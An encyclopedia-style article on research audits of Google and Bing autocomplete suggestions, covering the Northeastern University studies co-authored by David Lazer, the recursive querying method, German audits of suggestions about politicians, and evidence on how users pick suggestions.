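# David Lazer's co-authored audits of search autocomplete suggestions

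## Search suggestions and the 2018 study of political queries

Autocomplete is a search engine feature that suggests complete queries while a person is still typing. These autocomplete suggestions, which Google calls "predictions", appear in a list under the search box and change as the person types. Selecting one opens its results page. Jhaver (2026), in *Users’ Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions*, describes the feature as standard on nearly all mainstream search engines.

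People outside a search company can see its suggestions but not how it produces them. To learn more, researchers at Northeastern University in Boston collected suggestions in bulk for two studies. For *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018) gathered Google's suggestions for a set of political queries in the weeks around Donald Trump's first inauguration. Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied only suggestions in *Auditing Autocomplete*.

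Ronald Robertson, the first author of both papers, was a doctoral student in network science at the time. His advisers were Christo Wilson, a computer scientist, and David Lazer, a political scientist, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Ronald E. Robertson*. Lazer is the second author of the 2018 paper and the third author of the 2019 paper, which Shan Jiang also co-wrote.

### What Google has said about its suggestions

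Google says on its current help page that suggestions reflect real searches. Its systems look for common queries that match what the person has begun to type, and also consider the query's language and location, trending interest and the person's past searches. Some suggestions of single words or phrases also draw on word patterns across the web. Robertson and colleagues worked from a similar account that Google gave in 2017, which listed the typed terms, their popularity and freshness, the person's search and browsing histories, and trending topics in the area. Popularity is therefore only one of several factors, and Google warns readers not to check suggestions against Google Trends, its public tool for measuring interest in a search term.

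A second process removes suggestions. Automated systems try to catch those that are violent, sexually explicit, hateful, disparaging or dangerous, and staff remove any that the systems miss, along with close variants. The current rules also bar any suggestion that a reader could take as a position for or against a political figure or party, and any that attaches a disparaging term to a named person.

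An outsider has trouble telling the two processes apart. An expected suggestion may be missing because few people search for it, the query is too new, or a filter removed it, and the list looks the same in each case. Most disputes over autocomplete stem from this ambiguity.

### Algorithm audits and their origin

In an algorithm audit, researchers test a system from outside by varying the inputs, recording the outputs and inferring from the pattern what the system does. The method comes from research on discrimination. Riach and Rich, in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, trace it to Britain in the 1960s, where sociologists sent matched actors of different races to apply for the same jobs and homes. In 1969, Jowell and Prescott-Clarke used written applications instead, answering job advertisements with pairs of letters that matched in qualifications and experience,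 so that the applicant's background was the only real difference.

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) instead credits the invention to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development in the 1970s. The disagreement may be partly about the name, since "audit" was the American term and British researchers often called their version "situation tests".

*Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known American example, a 2004 hiring experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan. The two researchers answered job postings with fictitious résumés under white-sounding or Black-sounding names. The white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. Because the researchers controlled what each employer received, they could attribute the gap to the name.

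Sandvig and colleagues proposed using this method to study internet platforms. A housing audit estimates how common discrimination is among landlords in general, whereas an algorithm audit usually examines one company's system. Metaxa and colleagues also distinguish audits from the experiments that companies run on their own users. An audit studies the system, so it can establish what a search engine offers people, but auditors mostly rely on theory to judge how that affects them.

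### Diakopoulos's tests of Google and Bing

An earlier test of autocomplete appeared in Slate in August 2013. In *Sex, Violence, and Autocomplete Algorithms*, Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies how journalists can investigate algorithms, reported on what Google and Bing keep out of their suggestions. Google had said it excluded a "narrow class" of queries related to pornography, violence, hate speech and copyright infringement, and Bing had said it detected adult or offensive content. Neither had explained exactly which queries fell into these categories.

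Diakopoulos began with 110 sex-related words, some from academic linguists and some from the slang website Urban Dictionary. He automatically submitted each word to Google and Bing and treated it as probably blocked if no suggestions came back. Google blocked more of the words outright. Bing more often kept the word and dropped the indecent completions, or treated the word as a typo and suggested something harmless. Bing also returned nothing for "homosexual". Microsoft, Bing's owner, explained that seemingly benign queries can sometimes lead to adult content. When Diakopoulos put "child" in front of the words, both engines were much stricter but still offered some suggestions related to child sexual abuse material.

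To test suggestions about violence, he put 348 verbs from a published word list into the phrases "How to X" and "How can I X". Many of the suggestions were about video games. Google made no suggestions for "how to brutalize", but it completed phrases about poisoning a cat and dismembering a human body. A Google representative conceded that the company sometimes misses things, and described a committee that met periodically to review complaints and suggest changes to the engineers.

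It is reasonable to read an empty list as a block when the word is common slang, but less so when the word is rare, because it may have had too few searches to produce suggestions. However, the tests used long lists of words and ran the sex-related ones on both Google and Bing, so the differences between the two engines do not depend on one chance example. Diakopoulos later argued, in the Tow Center's *Autocompletions on Google and Bing*, that autocomplete is an ideal case for this kind of reporting because the companies' published policies suggest what to test and their programming interfaces make it easy to collect many inputs and outputs.

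### The dispute over Hillary Clinton in 2016

The next prominent test was far less careful, but far more people heard about it. It followed a smaller puzzle about nicknames. In early June 2016, typing "lying" into Google brought up "lying Ted", Trump's name for Ted Cruz, his former rival for the Republican nomination. Typing "crooked" did not bring up "crooked Hillary", his name for the Democratic candidate Hillary Clinton. In Search Engine Land's *Google says it’s not deliberately filtering “Crooked Hillary” suggested search*, Danny Sullivan found that low interest could not explain the gap. For over a month, Americans had searched for "crooked Hillary" more than for "crooked smile", yet "crooked smile" was the top suggestion.

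But Sullivan found that Google also did not suggest "chicken Trump", a popular jibe at Trump for declining to debate Bernie Sanders. Bing suggested "crooked Hillary" but not "chicken Trump". Google told Sullivan that its removal filters worked the same way for every candidate, and pointed out that neither "lying Ted Cruz" nor "crooked Hillary Clinton", with the full names, produced any suggestions.

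On June 9 SourceFed posted a video accusing Google of manipulating searches in Clinton's favour. SourceFed was a YouTube channel with 1.7 million followers and no obvious political affiliation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Is Google manipulating search results in favor of Hillary Clinton?* (2016). The video relied on a few examples. In one, reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, "Hillary Clinton cr" did not lead to "criminal charges" on Google, though it did on Bing and Yahoo, while "Donald Trump ra" brought up "racist". In another, reported in The Week's *Google denies charges that it biases search results*, "Hillary Clinton ind" led to "Indiana", where SourceFed expected "indictment".

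Google (2016) replied within days that its algorithm avoids completing a person's name with offensive or disparaging terms, and that the filter follows the same rules "no matter who the person is". Google had added the filter after complaints that autocomplete too often produced hurtful queries about people. Snopes, a fact-checking site, tried other names and could not get Google to label anyone a criminal, which fits the company's account. The "racist" example, if SourceFed reported it correctly, fits that account less well. Either the filter missed that suggestion or the rule did not cover the word.

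A filter that applies the same rule to everyone can still hide more about one candidate than another, depending on which words people search for and which words the filter covers. SourceFed's evidence was not enough to measure this difference. Rhea Drysdale, a critic of the video quoted by IAPP, complained that its makers were "just choosing random words and searching on them". Drysdale also noted that the publicity would affect the evidence, because viewers would run the same searches and change what Google suggested next. Settling the question required a list of queries fixed in advance and a record of what many different people saw.

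### The 2018 study

Robertson and colleagues had both, although they were mainly interested in how Google tailors its results pages to the person searching and did not set out to settle the Clinton dispute. They used suggestions partly to produce more queries. They remarked that most earlier writing on Google's suggestions was informal, consisting of guides to manipulating the list and attempts, like those of Diakopoulos, to find censorship or defamation in it.

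The researchers recruited 187 people in the United States through two online subject pools, Prolific and CrowdFlower, on six dates between January 19 and February 17, 2017. The participants were 32 years old on average and leaned liberal. Only 22% rated Trump positively, compared with his average approval of 42.3% in national polls at the time. Each participant answered a survey and then installed a Chrome extension, which ran searches from their own computer with their cookies, logins and search history in place. Diakopoulos had also automated his queries, but the extension could collect what Google showed to real account holders.

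The extension worked from 21 root queries. A root query is the query from which the collection of suggestions starts. The list was as follows:

| Category | Root queries |
|---|---|
| US president | 2017 US President, US President |
| Inauguration | Trump inauguration, inauguration, President inauguration |
| Political party | Democrat, Republican, Independent |
| Political ideology | liberal, moderate, conservative |
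| Political actors | Donald, Trump, Donald Trump, Mike, Pence, Mike Pence |
| Foreign entities | China, Russia, Putin, UN |

The extension searched for each of the 21 roots, retrieved Google's four suggestions for it, called child suggestions, and added them to the end of its queue. It then searched for those too, so a complete run consisted of 21 × (1 + 4) = 105 queries. It ran every search simultaneously in an ordinary window and in an incognito window, which does not use the participant's existing cookies, and saved both results pages.

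The participants produced 15,337 queries, of which 3,624 were roots and 11,713 came from Google's suggestions. If all 187 had finished, the total would have been 19,635. The shortfall is about 8% for the roots and 25% for the suggestions. The order of the queue probably explains the difference, since anyone who stopped early would have missed suggestions before roots.

Some roots gave nearly everyone the same suggestions and others did not. To compare them, Robertson and colleagues counted the different suggestions that each root produced across all participants, and put the count on a scale from 0 to 1:

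variability = (unique suggestions − 4) / (69 − 4)

The lowest possible count is four, because a root yields four suggestions even when everyone gets the same list. "China" had the highest count in the data, 69, and therefore scores 65/65 = 1. "2017 US President" produced the same four suggestions for every participant and was the only root to score 0/65 = 0. A root with 30 unique suggestions would score 26/65 = 0.40.

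The score is easy to compute but rather coarse. A suggestion that one participant saw counts as much as one that a hundred saw, so two roots can both score 0.40 even if the first gave almost everyone the same list, with scattered rare exceptions, and the second gave nearly everyone a different list. The most varied root in this sample sets the top of the scale, so a score of 0.40 in another study would not represent the same amount of variation.

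The variability score also does not show why suggestions varied. Google said that it took account of location, personal history and current trends. Participants differed in location and history, and they ran their searches on different days over a month. Comparing ordinary and incognito windows could isolate the effect of cookies on results pages, but the variability score pools suggestions from all participants and dates. A high score for "China" therefore does not prove that Google fitted suggestions about China to people's politics. The suggestions may have varied because the news changed or because people in different cities saw different lists.

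The study found that personalization of results pages was fairly low overall, and 19.3% higher for participants logged in to a Google account than for those who were not. *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, a companion paper by Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), also with 187 participants, reported little evidence for the "filter bubble", the idea that personalized results mostly show people what fits their existing beliefs.

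The extension searched for each child suggestion and saved its results page, but it did not collect the suggestions Google would offer for that child. The 2018 data therefore don't show what someone would be offered after picking a suggestion and searching again from there. Two roots with equal scores could differ completely at that step. The children of one might lead back to the root and to each other, so that a person who kept following suggestions would keep returning to the same few queries, while the children of the other might lead to subjects unrelated to politics.

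Following suggestions further in participants' browsers would have been difficult. With four suggestions per query, a second step would add up to 16 queries for each root, or 336 per person on top of the 105, and a quarter of the suggestion searches were already missing. Robertson and colleagues wrote that future audits should develop methods for studying these "suggestion structures". In 2019 they did so with recursive algorithm interrogation, which submits each suggestion as a new query.

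## The recursive querying method of 2019

In recursive algorithm interrogation, a program submits a root query and then submits the resulting suggestions as new queries, down to a depth that the researcher sets. The root query is at depth 0, its suggestions are at depth 1, and their suggestions are at depth 2. The 2018 study stopped at depth 1.

The researchers' software for this, gitronald's *suggests*, is available on the code-sharing site GitHub and works with Google and Bing. Haak and Schaer (2022), in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, reused the method for a German audit and describe how it builds up its data. The program works as follows:

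1. Submit the root query.
2. Record the suggestions in the order in which the search engine ranks them, usually up to ten, with the root as their parent.
3. Submit each suggestion that is new and record its suggestions in the same way. If a suggestion has come up before, note which query led to it this time, but do not submit it again.
4. When every query at one depth is done, go on to the next.
5. Stop at the chosen depth, or earlier if nothing new appears.

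This order is breadth-first, because the program finishes one depth before it starts the next. A depth-first program would follow the first suggestion down to the maximum depth before it returned to the second. Breadth-first order works better when the program skips repeats, because it first reaches each query by the shortest route from the root. A depth-first program might first reach a query by a longer route, record it at the maximum depth and never collect its suggestions.

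### Trees, networks and the number of requests

Suppose query A returns B and C, B returns C and D, and C returns A and D. The program submits A, then B and C. Only D is new among the suggestions from B and C, so the program submits it next. If D returns nothing, the crawl ends after four requests.

Researchers can arrange these records in two ways. A suggestion tree shows them as branches from the root, with B and C below A, C and D below B, and A and D below C, which makes seven entries for four different queries. A suggestion network shows each query once, as a node, with an arrow to each of its suggestions. In this example it has four nodes and six arrows. The network shows more clearly that B and C both lead directly to D and that C leads back to A, so someone who kept picking suggestions could cycle between A and C indefinitely. If no query appeared twice, the tree and the network would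 have the same shape.

Skipping repeats also keeps the crawl manageable. If each query returns at most b suggestions and the crawl runs to depth d, the number of requests for one root cannot exceed

1 + b + b² + … + b^d

The 1 is the root query, b is the maximum number of queries at depth 1, b² is the maximum at depth 2, and so on. With ten suggestions per query and a depth of 3, the limit is 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 requests.

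Time is the main cost. In a recursive crawl, *suggests* waits about one second between requests, and gitronald warns that users who do not restrict their speed will find themselves blocked. At exactly one request per second, with ten suggestions per query, the longest possible crawls from one root are:

| Depth | Maximum requests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 seconds |
| 2 | 111 | about 2 minutes |
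| 3 | 1,111 | about 19 minutes |
| 4 | 11,111 | about 3 hours |
| 5 | 111,111 | about 31 hours |

The 21 root queries of the 2018 study would need at most 23,331 requests to reach depth 3, which one computer could make in six and a half hours. That many requests would have been far too much to ask of each participant in 2018.

### The "abortion" example

The documentation for *suggests* includes a crawl of Google from the root query "abortion", run on May 21, 2019, with a maximum depth of 4. The crawl illustrates the software and is not a finding of the 2019 paper.

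Google returned ten suggestions. The first was "abortion" itself. When a query appears among its own suggestions, it forms a self-loop, an arrow from a node back to itself. The software marks it and does not submit the query again. The other nine suggestions added these words to the root, in order: "laws 2019", "pill", "law", "statistics", "definition", "clinic", "protest day", "facts" and "movie".

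The software then converts the results to an edge list, a table with one row for each arrow in the network. Each row holds the query, the suggestion, the suggestion's rank, the depth, the search engine and the time of the request. A further step reduces each suggestion to the words that it adds to the query before it. Four of the rows look like this:

| Query | Suggestion | After reduction |
|---|---|---|
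| abortion | abortion laws 2019 | abortion → laws 2019 |
| abortion | abortion pill | abortion → pill |
| abortion | abortion protest day | abortion → protest day |
| abortion laws 2019 | abortion laws 2019 georgia | laws 2019 → georgia |

The first and last rows join into a chain, "abortion" → "laws 2019" → "georgia". gitronald calls the reduced graph an association network. It is easier to read than the full graph, and it connects branches that add the same words. If "abortion clinic" led to "abortion clinic georgia", for instance, both branches would lead to a single "georgia" node. The graph would show Georgia as a recurring subject, but a reader could not tell from that node that one query was about legislation and the other was a search for a clinic.

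The crawl log covers about thirteen and a half minutes. The entries printed in the documentation are a little over a second apart, which implies roughly 700 requests, far below the maximum of 11,111 for depth 4. Some of the difference probably comes from repeated suggestions and some from queries that returned fewer than ten.

A crawl can also drift, as it does at the end of the log. The last queries include "anti abortion movie unplanned trailer" and then "cast of unplanned wedding", which has no evident connection to abortion. Robertson and colleagues had noted in 2018 that some suggestions might not clearly relate to the topic of their root. Drift grows with depth because each step starts from the latest suggestion, without reference to the root. Haak and Schaer dealt with this by cutting off branches that had lost their connection to the root query.

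### Reading the graph

gitronald drew the association network in Gephi, a program for displaying graphs. The size of each node represents its PageRank, a measure that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. A node scores highly if many arrows point to it, especially arrows from other high-scoring nodes. One way to picture the calculation is to imagine a person who follows arrows at random and occasionally jumps to a random node. A node's PageRank is the share of time that this person would spend there in the long run.

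The colours represent communities, which are groups of nodes with more links among themselves than chance would produce. Gephi finds them with the Louvain method, which starts with each node in its own group and moves nodes into neighbouring groups wherever this increases the surplus of internal links. The method then treats each group as a single node and repeats the process until no move increases the surplus. It uses only the links, so a researcher still has to read the queries in a group to decide what they have in common.

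A large "georgia" node would have a high PageRank, meaning that many routes in the network lead to it, whether or not many people search for it. In its basic form, PageRank treats all the arrows from a node alike, so the imaginary person is as likely to pick the last suggestion as the first, though real people may strongly prefer the top of the list.

### Automated requests and real people

Unlike the 2018 browser extension, *suggests* runs on the researcher's own computer, without a person typing the searches. This allows much greater depth but provides no evidence about individual people. The Network Science Institute announced a talk on Robertson's doctoral thesis and listed one chapter on audits with surveys, real users and simulated activity, followed by one on methods for collecting "ecologically valid data", meaning data that reflect ordinary use.

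Anonymous requests are better for some purposes. *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (2021), a study of stereotypes in language models, collected suggestions through the public interfaces of Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. The researchers queried them anonymously so that the suggestions would mainly reflect what other people had searched for. Auditors comparing two search engines have a similar reason to keep personal histories out of the data.

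Even without personalization, a program may receive suggestions that people never see. AlgorithmWatch's *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* reported relatively few slanderous or false suggestions from Bing, but noted that Bing responded so slowly that some suggestions might never have appeared in a user's browser. Among queries that did return a suggestion, Bing offered more slanderous ones than Google. A crawler that waits for every reply would record Bing's output accurately, including the late suggestions, but would overstate what a fast typist sees.

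Suggestions also vary by location. Google gives the example of "driving test", which brings up different place names in California and Ontario, and the spelling "centre" for Canadians. In *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians*, Pradel, Haak and colleagues (2024) collected suggestions for 793 politicians through proxy servers, which made the requests appear to come from ten European countries. On June 20, 2019, suggestions for the German chancellor Angela Merkel included queries about her health in Germany and France, but not in Portugal or on the Dutch-language list for Belgium. A crawl from one place would have recorded only one of these versions. Auditors can repeat the crawl from other places, but ten locations require ten times as many requests.

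A person's search history is harder to reproduce. According to Google's *How Search works with your activity*, someone who has searched for "chocolate cake" and then types "how to make" may be more likely to get "how to make chocolate frosting". Someone who explores a topic over several searches may therefore get different suggestions at the second or third step than an anonymous crawler records for the same query.

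Someone typing "abortion" also sees suggestions for "abo" and "abort", and may pick one before finishing the word. The crawler collects suggestions only for the text it submits. A researcher can start a crawl with an unfinished phrase, and the documentation for *suggests* gives the example "geese are ", which returned suggestions including "geese are evil" and "geese are mean". But every later query in a crawl is a complete suggestion. The German audit partly filled this gap by adding single letters to its root queries.

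Queries tend to lengthen as a crawl goes deeper, because suggestions often add words to the query before them. Google says that when few people have searched for a long phrase, its systems may predict only the next part of it, based on shorter phrases that are common. A suggestion at depth 4 may thus be a combination that hardly anyone has searched for in full. It still shows what Google offers, but it is weaker evidence of public interest than a suggestion for a short root.

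### Change over time

A crawl records suggestions at one time. Two of the suggestions for "abortion", "abortion laws 2019" and "abortion protest day", were clearly topical, and a crawl a year earlier or later might have missed both. Pradel and colleagues compared the German suggestions for Merkel across two fortnights in 2019 and found a larger change in June, when the news covered her trembling at a public event, than in late January. They also found that suggestions for politicians were generally less stable in the politicians' own countries, so a single crawl goes out of date faster for some combinations of root and location than for others.

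Lurie and Mulligan (2021), in *Searching for Representation*, cite the 2019 paper for high turnover in Google's suggestions. In their own audit, they collected Google's results pages for searches for members of Congress twice, about a week apart. The top result changed for 30% of the queries, yet the share of misleading top results stayed at about 12%. The same design would suit suggestion networks, since only a second crawl would show whether the overall pattern, such as the number of loops back to the root, stays much the same when individual suggestions change.

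Haak and Schaer prefer one deep crawl to months of repeated collection from the root query alone. They argue that people search over short periods, so a dataset that pools suggestions from many months contains combinations that never appeared together. They also point out that people reformulate their queries as they search, and so see suggestions beyond the first list. This is a good argument for using recursion to study what one person could come across in an evening. It does not help with studying trends, and a full crawl contains far more than one person would see, since nobody opens hundreds of lists in a session.

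### Missing data on use

Neither a deep crawl nor a repeated one records how many people follow each arrow from a query to a suggestion. Robertson and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that they had not captured how people might interact with the pathways they collected, and said data on how people browse and select suggestions were largely unavailable. Search companies could supply such data from their query logs, but Pradel and colleagues note that these data are rare, mainly because of privacy concerns, and that users can be identified from logs even after pseudonymization.

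Without such data, researchers have no firm basis for giving some suggestions more weight than others. Haak and Schaer considered weighting suggestions by their distance from the root, but found no statistical evidence on how much less visible the deeper ones are. They therefore gave a suggestion several steps down a tree the same weight as one directly below the root.

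## Results for Google and Bing, and a later German audit

Robertson and colleagues used recursive algorithm interrogation to compare Google with Bing, including at the deeper levels of suggestions. Haak and Schaer take the findings to imply that Google produces more suggestions than Bing, and more varied ones. Mustafaraj, Lurie and Devine, in *The Case for Voter-Centered Audits of Search Engines During Political Elections* (2020), cite the paper on the sensitivity of suggestions to "external shocks", or real-world events. This is consistent with the high turnover that Lurie and Mulligan cite it for.

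A recursive crawl magnifies small differences between engines. If one engine returned ten new suggestions for every query and another returned eight, a crawl to depth 3 would take 1,111 requests on the first and 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 on the second. Shortening the lists by a fifth would cut the number of requests by almost half. Repeated suggestions also shrink a crawl. A smaller network for Bing could therefore come from shorter lists, more repetition, stricter filters or fewer past searches to draw on.

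### Differences between engines and political bias

The number and variety of suggestions do not measure political bias. Google could return twice as many suggestions as Bing for every politician without favoring any party. To find political bias, auditors have to compare politicians or parties within each engine, and Haak and Schaer note that the 2019 paper did not aim to do this.

In a small example from a 2016 Gulf News column, Bing's suggestions for "Donald Trump is" included "a lying racist" and "the antichrist", and its suggestions for Hillary Clinton included "a lying crook" and "a practising witch". Google's suggestions were milder for both candidates but included "dead" for each. The engines clearly differed in how much abuse they let through, but these examples give little reason to think either favoured one candidate.

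Fabian Haak has since tried to measure bias directly in a study of 352 US politicians, described in Bruns's conference report *Assessing Bias in Search Query Suggestions* (2025). Haak collected about 47,000 unique suggestions from Google and Bing. Because bias in a short query is often implicit, he had language models compare suggestions two at a time and used the results to rank them all. Biased suggestions were somewhat more common on Google, but those on Bing had a higher average bias score.

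Suggestions in Haak's data were also more biased for Republicans and for younger politicians. The Republican result, unlike the 2019 one, is a difference between parties, but it could come from what people search for as well as from how the engines choose suggestions. *Investigating Bias in Political Search Query Suggestions by Relative Comparison with LLMs* (2024) found similar average bias on two engines for most political topics, but Bing's suggestions were more biased on "Democrats" and "Republicans". Suggestions tended to vary more within a topic than between topics, so a few examples could easily give the wrong impression of an engine.

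The choice of categories can also affect the result. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models before major elections* (2026) classified pages in search results by whether their topics mattered more to Republicans or to Democrats. Around a US presidential election, Google strongly favoured topics that mattered more to Republicans, at 83%. Excluding the economy, which mattered to voters generally, lowered the figure to 62%. A page on a topic that matters to Republicans does not necessarily take a Republican view of it.

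### Earlier German studies of politicians' names

German researchers were already looking for bias in suggestions by repeatedly collecting the first list for the same names. Malte Bonart and colleagues built a system for this and tested it on four months of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo suggestions for 630 search terms, mostly names of politicians. They sorted the suggestions by topic and counted the different words in each topic for each politician. They found only minor signs of bias.

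Their count gave a suggestion that appeared once the same weight as one that appeared every day, a weakness it shares with the variability score of the 2018 study. It also ignored the order of the list. Haak and Schaer's *Perception-Aware Bias Detection for Query Suggestions*, published in 2021, addressed both problems. By then the collection covered 34 months and 3,047 search terms, and the gender analysis included 818 men and 420 women. Haak and Schaer scored each politician on each topic with a measure borrowed from research on search rankings, discounted cumulative gain:

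DCG = Σ (2^Pᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1), for ranks i = 1 to 10

Pᵢ is the proportion of suggestions at rank i that belong to the topic. The divisor is 1 at the first rank, 2 at the third and about 3.5 at the tenth, so suggestions count more near the top of the list, where people are more likely to notice them.

The average score for political and economic suggestions was 0.70 for men and 0.49 for women. These suggestions also appeared about one rank lower for women. Older politicians had more political suggestions and fewer personal ones than younger politicians. The differences were statistically significant, but gender, age, party and home state together explained only about 5% of the variation in the political scores.

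In *How affect shapes online information seeking about political actors*, Puschmann and colleagues (2025) tracked the browsers of 1,863 Germans and found that their actual searches for female politicians also concerned personal lives and physical attributes somewhat more often than their searches for male politicians did. The first list of suggestions may therefore largely reflect a difference in what people want to know.

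### The recursive audit of 2022

Haak and Schaer expected a deeper crawl to reveal more. They argued that search engines or their users usually catch offensive suggestions, but that a single list of ten suggestions can't show a skew in the topics attached to a group of people. For their 2022 audit, which they posted online again in January 2026, they chose 55 German politicians, 35 of them men. The group consisted of federal ministers and their predecessors, the heads of the state governments, and current and former leaders of the seven largest parties.

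The researchers crawled Google's autocomplete suggestions to a depth of 8 over two days in February 2022. They also submitted each politician's name followed by each letter from a to z, which raised the maximum number of suggestions at the first level from 10 to 270. The crawl collected 21,407 suggestions, an average of 389 per politician. Much of this total could have come from the added letters, so the data may be less deep than the maximum depth of 8 implies.

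After removing the politicians' names, Haak and Schaer had 8,899 unique suggestions, including 800 for Olaf Scholz, the chancellor, and 48 for Andreas Bovenschulte, the head of Bremen's government. They then cut branches that had lost the politician's name, such as those below "wissing", which is a town as well as the surname of the minister Volker Wissing. They also dropped Gerd Müller, a former minister, because most suggestions for his name were about the footballer. After further cleaning, 7,919 suggestions remained.

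To sort these by topic, they used Word2Vec, a model that represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. For a suggestion of several words, they took the average. They then grouped the suggestions with k-means clustering. This method places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. Three groups fitted the data best:

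- Political and economic, such as "ministry of labor" and "election 2022"
- Locations, such as "Berlin" and "Aachen university"
- Personal, such as "divorce wife" and "hair dresser"

The groups are rough, with "election berlin" placed under locations and some suggestions that were not in German placed in the personal group. Haak and Schaer considered the clustering the audit's main weakness, partly because Word2Vec was trained on ordinary text, which differs from search queries.

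Finally, they used linear regression to test whether the share of suggestions in each group depended on a politician's gender, age, party or office. With gender as the only explanatory variable, the equation is:

share = β₀ + β₁ × female + error

The variable "female" is 1 for women and 0 for men. β₀ is then the average share for men, and β₁ is the difference between the averages for women and men. If 40% of men's suggestions and 46% of women's were political, for example, β₀ would be 40 and β₁ would be 6. R² is the proportion of the variation between politicians that the variable explains, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if gender made no difference. Haak and Schaer counted p values up to 0.05 as significant, which gave six results:

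| Group of politicians | Difference in suggestions | R² | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | More political | 0.074 | 0.045 |
| Women | Fewer locations | 0.096 | 0.022 |
| Current ministers | More political | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Current ministers | Fewer personal | 0.092 | 0.025 |
| Former ministers | More personal | 0.103 | 0.017 |
| CSU members | Fewer political | 0.071 | 0.049 |

The CSU is the Christian Social Union, a Bavarian party. Haak and Schaer treated any significant difference between groups as bias. That is a reasonable starting point for gender but less so for office, because people have an obvious reason to search for a current minister's policies.

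### The reversed gender result

The first row of the table was surprising because both earlier studies had found fewer political suggestions for women. It is also one of the weakest results. Haak and Schaer report no correction for multiple comparisons, although they tested gender, age, seven parties and several offices against the three topic shares and the total number of suggestions. With at least 40 tests, about two would be significant by chance even if none of these attributes mattered. The Bonferroni correction, which is simple and strict, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Applying it to only the three tests of gender and topic lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, which neither gender result meets.

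The three shares also depend on one another because they add up to 100% for each politician. Women had a smaller share of location suggestions than men and almost the same share of personal ones (R² = 0.003, p = 0.702), so their larger political share mostly reflects their smaller location share. If a different method had counted suggestions like "election berlin" as political, the difference in political share might have shrunk or disappeared.

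Holding office may also explain some of this. Current ministers had more political suggestions. The government that took office in December 2021 appointed equal numbers of women and men as ministers, but men made up 64% of the sample, so women in the sample were probably more likely than men to be current ministers. A regression with gender as its only variable would attribute some of the effect of office to gender.

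Haak and Schaer suggest that the audit's data differ from those of the earlier studies. The earlier studies used single-word suggestions collected over many months, while the audit included longer suggestions and took place over two days. They assume that a suggestion's length is unrelated to its topic, and on that basis conclude that bias differs between the first list and the rarer suggestions further down. They also acknowledge that the clustering and regression may not suit such short texts.

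Depth could well matter, since biased suggestions tended to appear further down on both engines in Haak's later American data, according to Bruns. The audit also differed from the 2021 study in covering 55 leading politicians instead of more than a thousand, and in using plain percentages, which showed less bias than rank-weighted scores when Haak and Schaer compared the two in 2021. Timing may have mattered more for women, since Pradel and colleagues found that suggestions for female politicians changed more over time.

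The audit's own data could help to separate these explanations. If the suggestions for the bare names alone were less political for women, and the balance reversed only at deeper levels, depth would be the likely cause. If the suggestions for the bare names were already more political for women, the explanation would have to be the choice of politicians, the date or the way the suggestions were sorted.

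### The choice of root queries

Mustafaraj and colleagues raise a more basic objection to any audit built on politicians' names. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, they asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, what they had searched for or would search for about the election. The 392 eligible voters whose answers they kept supplied 2,526 phrases, and 84% of the queries appeared only once. Only 391 phrases mentioned a candidate, and about half of those added something to the name, as in "Bredeson stance on healthcare". Other people wanted to know who was running, where to vote or how to register. None of the 21 root queries in the 2018 study concerned the practical side of voting.

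The searches were survey answers rather than logged queries, and the respondents did not represent the whole electorate. Still, nearly 80% said they had probably made the searches or probably would. The variety of their answers is also hard to attribute to the sample alone.

Researchers have had trouble guessing what voters type, even when they look beyond names. For a 2019 audit of Google, Desheng Hu, with Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, took partisan phrases from politicians' speeches. Mustafaraj and colleagues compared 495 of these phrases with the searches voters gave in their survey and found only seven exact matches, including "gun control" and "early voting". Yet 69% of the respondents had given at least one search that Mustafaraj's team judged biased.

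Recursion solves part of this problem. A crawl from "Bredeson" could reach "Bredeson stance on healthcare" without anyone thinking of it in advance. It is much less likely to reach "where can I vote", and the German audit would have discarded that query anyway because it does not contain the politician's name. A crawl also cannot find searches that the engine never suggests. Mustafaraj and colleagues warn against relying on suggestions alone because the filters hide some of what people search for.

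A better approach would be to take the root queries from voters and then follow the suggestions. On June 11, 2019, the day of a primary election in Virginia, Mustafaraj and colleagues used the 2019 team's software to collect Google's suggestions in Virginia and Massachusetts for 40 phrases chosen from their survey, such as "voting" and "where to vote". They collected ten suggestions per phrase in each state, 800 in total, but did not follow them further.

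## Whether suggestions change what people search for

Worries about autocomplete usually combine three claims: that people click on suggestions, that suggestions lead them to searches they would not otherwise have made, and that these searches change their opinions. Each claim needs its own evidence, because someone who already meant to search for "where to vote" may click on that suggestion just to save typing, and someone who follows an unexpected suggestion may keep the same views.

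### Clicks and changed searches

*On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion* (Mitra, Shokouhi and colleagues, 2014) was the first large-scale study of how people use suggestions, and it drew on Bing's query logs. People were most likely to use a suggestion after typing about half of the query, especially at the end of a word, and they used suggestions low in the list much less than those near the top. Their likelihood of using one also varied with the distance between the query's letters on the keyboard. Many people therefore probably click suggestions to save effort, since that distance affects typing but is unrelated to the subject of the search.

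Researchers cannot tell from query logs what people would have typed without suggestions. A small user study, *How users interact with query suggestions*, gives slightly better evidence. Its 18 participants each worked through 21 search tasks while software recorded their screens and keystrokes. They took a suggestion in 54% of queries, and when they didn't, what they typed still matched a suggestion almost 80% of the time. Participants used suggestions for speed, spelling, better results and inspiration. Using them for better results or inspiration could change what a person searches for, while using them for speed or spelling leaves the intended search largely the same.

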